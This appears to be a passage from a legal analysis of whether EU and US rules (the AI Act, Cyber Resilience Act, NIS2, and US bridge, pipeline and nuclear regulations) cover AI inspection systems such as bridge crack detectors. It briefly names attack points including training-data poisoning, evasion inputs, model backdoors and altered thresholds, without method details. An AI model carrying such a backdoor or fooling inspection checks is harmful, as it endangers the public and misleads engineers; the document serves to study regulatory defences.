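Samsami argues that Annex III of the EU AI Act does not cover AI systems that inspect infrastructure such as bridges. Point 2 of the annex lists safety components used in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Samsami reads this as a closed list that excludes bridges, tunnels and buildings, and reads "management and operation" as excluding inspection. If so, the Act would not cover the function that an engineer would consider most critical to safety.

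The list is closed, but the other two steps are open to challenge. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, count detecting the need for maintenance or inspection as a safety function if neglect could directly endanger the infrastructure and people or property. They give the example of a system that detects worn parts, which is close to what a crack detector does. Another example concerns bridges. These examples suggest high-risk status, but others in the draft suggest the opposite.

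| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects worn parts of critical infrastructure | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | Missed maintenance could directly cause harm |
| Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
| Predicts road-infrastructure maintenance | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Predicts gas-pipeline maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
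| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect a problem but not intervene |
| Checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters | No | It only gives a worker recommendations |

The meter example appears in both the draft and *Critical Infrastructure*, the Commission's public list of examples on the AI Act Service Desk. That list also excludes a system that warns a grid operator of a coming outage, because the system only adds to the operator's options. An inspection model that flags photographs for an engineer could be described the same way.

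The draft's reasons are hard to reconcile. The patrol robot is excluded because it only detects, but the draft elsewhere treats detection as a safety function. The heavy-object system counts as a safety component even though the bridge can operate without it, yet the same reason counts against the predictive maintenance system. Urgency may explain the difference. An overloaded bridge may fall within minutes, while a maintenance forecast usually leaves months to act. Some cracks can wait for the next repair season, but the one at Memphis closed the bridge at once, so a crack could belong in either category.

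Even a favourable reading would not cover every bridge. The European Commission limits this category to operators that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. It also says to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. The case for high-risk status is therefore strongest when a designated road authority uses a model to clear photographs that nobody else checks. The case is weaker if inspectors still examine every weld, and a county without the designation is outside the category regardless of what its model does.

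Railways also fall outside point 2, because they are not road traffic. The draft excludes oil pipelines and AI safety components in nuclear energy production, so it would not cover a model like the one at Ringhals. It excludes AI used only for cybersecurity too, such as a program that monitors an inspection archive for tampering.

Samsami's conclusion may still prove right for most inspection software, but the predictive-maintenance examples are better support for it than the claim that the list never covers structures. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026), the draft is not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the question remains open. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification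 2026* (2026).

### The route through product law

An AI system can also be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies this way if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and if those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

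A bridge is not a product under those laws, and a drone that photographs a bridge isn't a component of it. The route fits sensors built into a product better. For example, an AI system built into a cable-car installation that checks the rope for broken wires could qualify, because Annex I covers cableways. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists monitoring maintenance requirements among the possible safety functions, but not quality control unrelated to safety, so a camera that rejects scratched shaver parts would not qualify.

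The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Suppliers decide the intended purpose, so they might try to avoid high-risk status by advertising a crack detector as a maintenance planning tool. The second criterion limits that tactic, because a missed crack has the same consequences however the detector is advertised.

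The European Union now regulates AI in machinery largely through the Machinery Regulation and has ordered the Commission to add matching requirements to it, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A factory inspection machine that triggers an emergency stop would probably come under those rules. Requirements for rail and aviation products also come from those sectors' own laws, not directly from Article 15.

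### Cameras, software and operators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, matters even if an inspection model is not high-risk. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, such as a smart camera or an analysis program. Manufacturers must protect stored data, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. They must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

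These duties address the weaknesses in inspection cameras, such as the exposed configuration files in SICK cameras, more directly than Article 15 does. But the main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and mostly to products sold or substantially modified after that date, so they would not require a manufacturer to repair the old Cognex cameras. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning within 24 hours, and this duty also covers older products.

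A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. An owner should therefore ask whether the declaration is based on any tests for poisoning or evasion attacks, or only on ordinary software security.

The NIS2 Directive (2022) covers many medium-sized and large operators of energy, transport and water infrastructure. They must manage risks to their networks through measures that cover access rights, backups, staff and suppliers. They must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive treats the integrity of stored data as part of network security, so it covers an intruder changing "cracked" to "sound" in an archive, even if no AI is involved.

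Member states had to apply their national versions of NIS2 from 18 October 2024, but many were late, so the actual date varies by country. The directive sets no standard for how well a model must resist attack.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | National laws under NIS2 were due to apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
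| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems used by public authorities |

### US bridge rules govern the person

The National Bridge Inspection Standards, the federal rules for inspecting highway bridges, require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and participate actively throughout the inspection. Samsami searched the standards' full text and found no mention of artificial intelligence, automation, drones or unmanned equipment. The word "remote" appears only in a definition of probability.

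The rules therefore neither approve nor prohibit crack-detection models. They prevent an owner from replacing the team leader with a drone, but they don't require anyone to test the model that the team leader consults. Professional licensing adds an indirect limit. Under the model law that US state licensing boards use as a template, an engineer in "responsible charge" must have full professional knowledge of the work and be able to answer questions about the decisions made. An engineer who clears weld G because the software scored it 0.46 but can't explain the threshold may have a licensing problem, even without breaking any rule about AI.

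A team leader's presence protects against a swapped photograph or a false finding about visible damage. It helps less with a crack inside a weld, or on a large bridge where one person can't look closely at everything the drone photographs.

### US pipeline rules govern the record

Pipeline regulators learned the importance of records after a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010, killing eight people. The operator's records described the ruptured section as seamless pipe, but it had a lengthwise seam with defective welds.

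Federal rules issued in 2019 require "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records of the material properties and pressure limits of gas transmission pipelines. The federal pipeline regulator explained these terms in a 2012 bulletin. A traceable record links clearly to original information about the pipe. A verifiable record is confirmed by separate documents, and a complete record has a signature, date or other mark showing that it is final. If the records for pipes in certain populated areas don't meet this standard, the operator must re-establish the safe pressure, for instance with a pressure test.

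Checking an entry against a second document can expose a falsehood that a digital signature would not, but only if the second document is independent. An inspector who passed off one weld's X-ray as another's could also fill in a matching log sheet.

These requirements do not cover every inspection record. When operators test the welds that join sections of a gas pipeline, they must keep a record of how many welds were made, tested and rejected, and what happened to the rejected ones, for the life of the pipeline. That provision does not require them to keep the X-ray images, which a later examiner would need to rerun a model.

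Since 2021 a separate agency, the Transportation Security Administration, has issued directives that require operators of designated critical pipelines to separate their industrial and office networks, control access and report cyber incidents. These measures could keep an intruder out of an inspection archive, but they would not reveal a backdoor in a model that the operator chose to install.

### US nuclear rules cover all but the model

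Nuclear plants have the broadest duties. Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal quality-assurance rule, requires qualified people and procedures for nondestructive testing. Inspection records must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the result, whether it was acceptable and what was done about any deficiency. They must also be easy to identify and retrieve.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect computers that perform or support safety, security and emergency functions. It clearly covers a computer that controls a safety system, but may not cover a contractor's laptop that analyses ultrasonic data, depending on the laptop's function and connections.

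None of this was written for machine learning. A quality-assurance auditor could reasonably ask for a model's version and test results as part of a qualified procedure, but the rule does not mention training data or triggers. In May 2025 the president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to complete a broad revision of its regulations within 18 months, so the wording may change and operators should check the current text.

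### Standards for networks, AI management and inspection

IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, limits the connections between them and defines four levels of protection, from guarding against casual misuse to guarding against attackers with large resources. An owner could cite it in a contract to require that a camera verify the identity of anyone changing its settings. Its core technical parts date from 2013 to 2020 and contain no tests for evasion, poisoning or backdoors, so a camera could meet them and still run a model that was compromised before delivery.

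Among general AI standards, ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessments. Samsami points out that none of them helps an organisation decide how much protection to buy. Since 9 March 2026 the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has required its members to keep AI risk registers, but its standard does not specify what a register should contain.

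The standards meant to specify how to comply with Article 15 are unfinished. A company that follows an officially published EU standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest remain in development. ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 that address data poisoning, but following them does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

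Inspection standards cover ordinary errors more than attacks. Neither the DICONDE file format nor ENIQ's guidance on qualifying models sets a required level of resistance to attackers.

### Where the duties fall

In this table, "direct" means that a rule addresses the attack point, and "indirect" means that another duty may help. The AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems after the dates above. The bridge column covers the federal inspection standards, not state rules.

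| Attack point | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 | US bridges | US gas pipelines | US nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or model | Direct | Indirect: product and supplier security | None found | Indirect: records need separate confirmation | Indirect: qualified procedures |
| Sensor or scene | Direct if the input is designed to fool the model | Indirect: device security | Indirect: team leader on site | Indirect: records need separate confirmation | Indirect: qualified people and procedures |
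| Threshold and settings | Direct against outsiders | Direct | None found | Direct on designated networks | Direct if the cyber rule covers the computer |
| Human review | Direct | Indirect: staff training | Direct | Indirect: staff qualifications | Direct |
| Stored record | Indirect: event logs | Direct | Indirect: bridge files | Direct for the records covered | Direct |
| False entry by an authorised insider | None found in Article 15 | Indirect: access rights and staff controls | Indirect: quality checks | Indirect: records need separate confirmation | Indirect: quality assurance |

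The last row leaves out general criminal and fraud law, which prosecutors used in most of the insider cases described earlier. These laws punish people who knowingly submit false results, but only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

### New rules or old duties?

The argument for AI-specific rules is that bridge inspectors are responsible for their findings but have no way to notice a backdoor in the model. The supplier could search for one but may have no duty to do so. Samsami reports that suppliers in construction publish no failure rates, so buyers can't solve the problem by choosing the safest product. A rule could require suppliers to disclose where their training data came from and how the model performs under attack.

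One argument for relying on existing duties is that a robustness test would not have prevented any of the insider fraud cases described earlier. Duties to keep true records and protect networks also cover a changed threshold or an edited database. A detailed rule on adversarial testing might also be premature, since results vary so much from one object to another. Samsami cites the European Construction Industry Federation, which opposes new layers of liability where authorities enforce existing law and experts can audit and trace the use of AI.

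The argument that existing duties are enough is convincing for stored records, where the law needs better enforcement more than new concepts. It is weaker for the defect-detection model, because existing rules hold a person responsible for the inspection result, and that person often depends on a supplier the rules don't cover. Until the law changes, owners can close part of this gap by contract. The European Commission notes that operators, whether or not they have been designated as critical, may demand compliance with the high-risk requirements when they buy a system.

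Regulators could also add narrow duties to the rules inspectors already follow. For example, a bridge rule modeled on the reporting duties in the US rail waiver on automated track measurement could require reports to state the model version, the threshold and the name of anyone who changed it.
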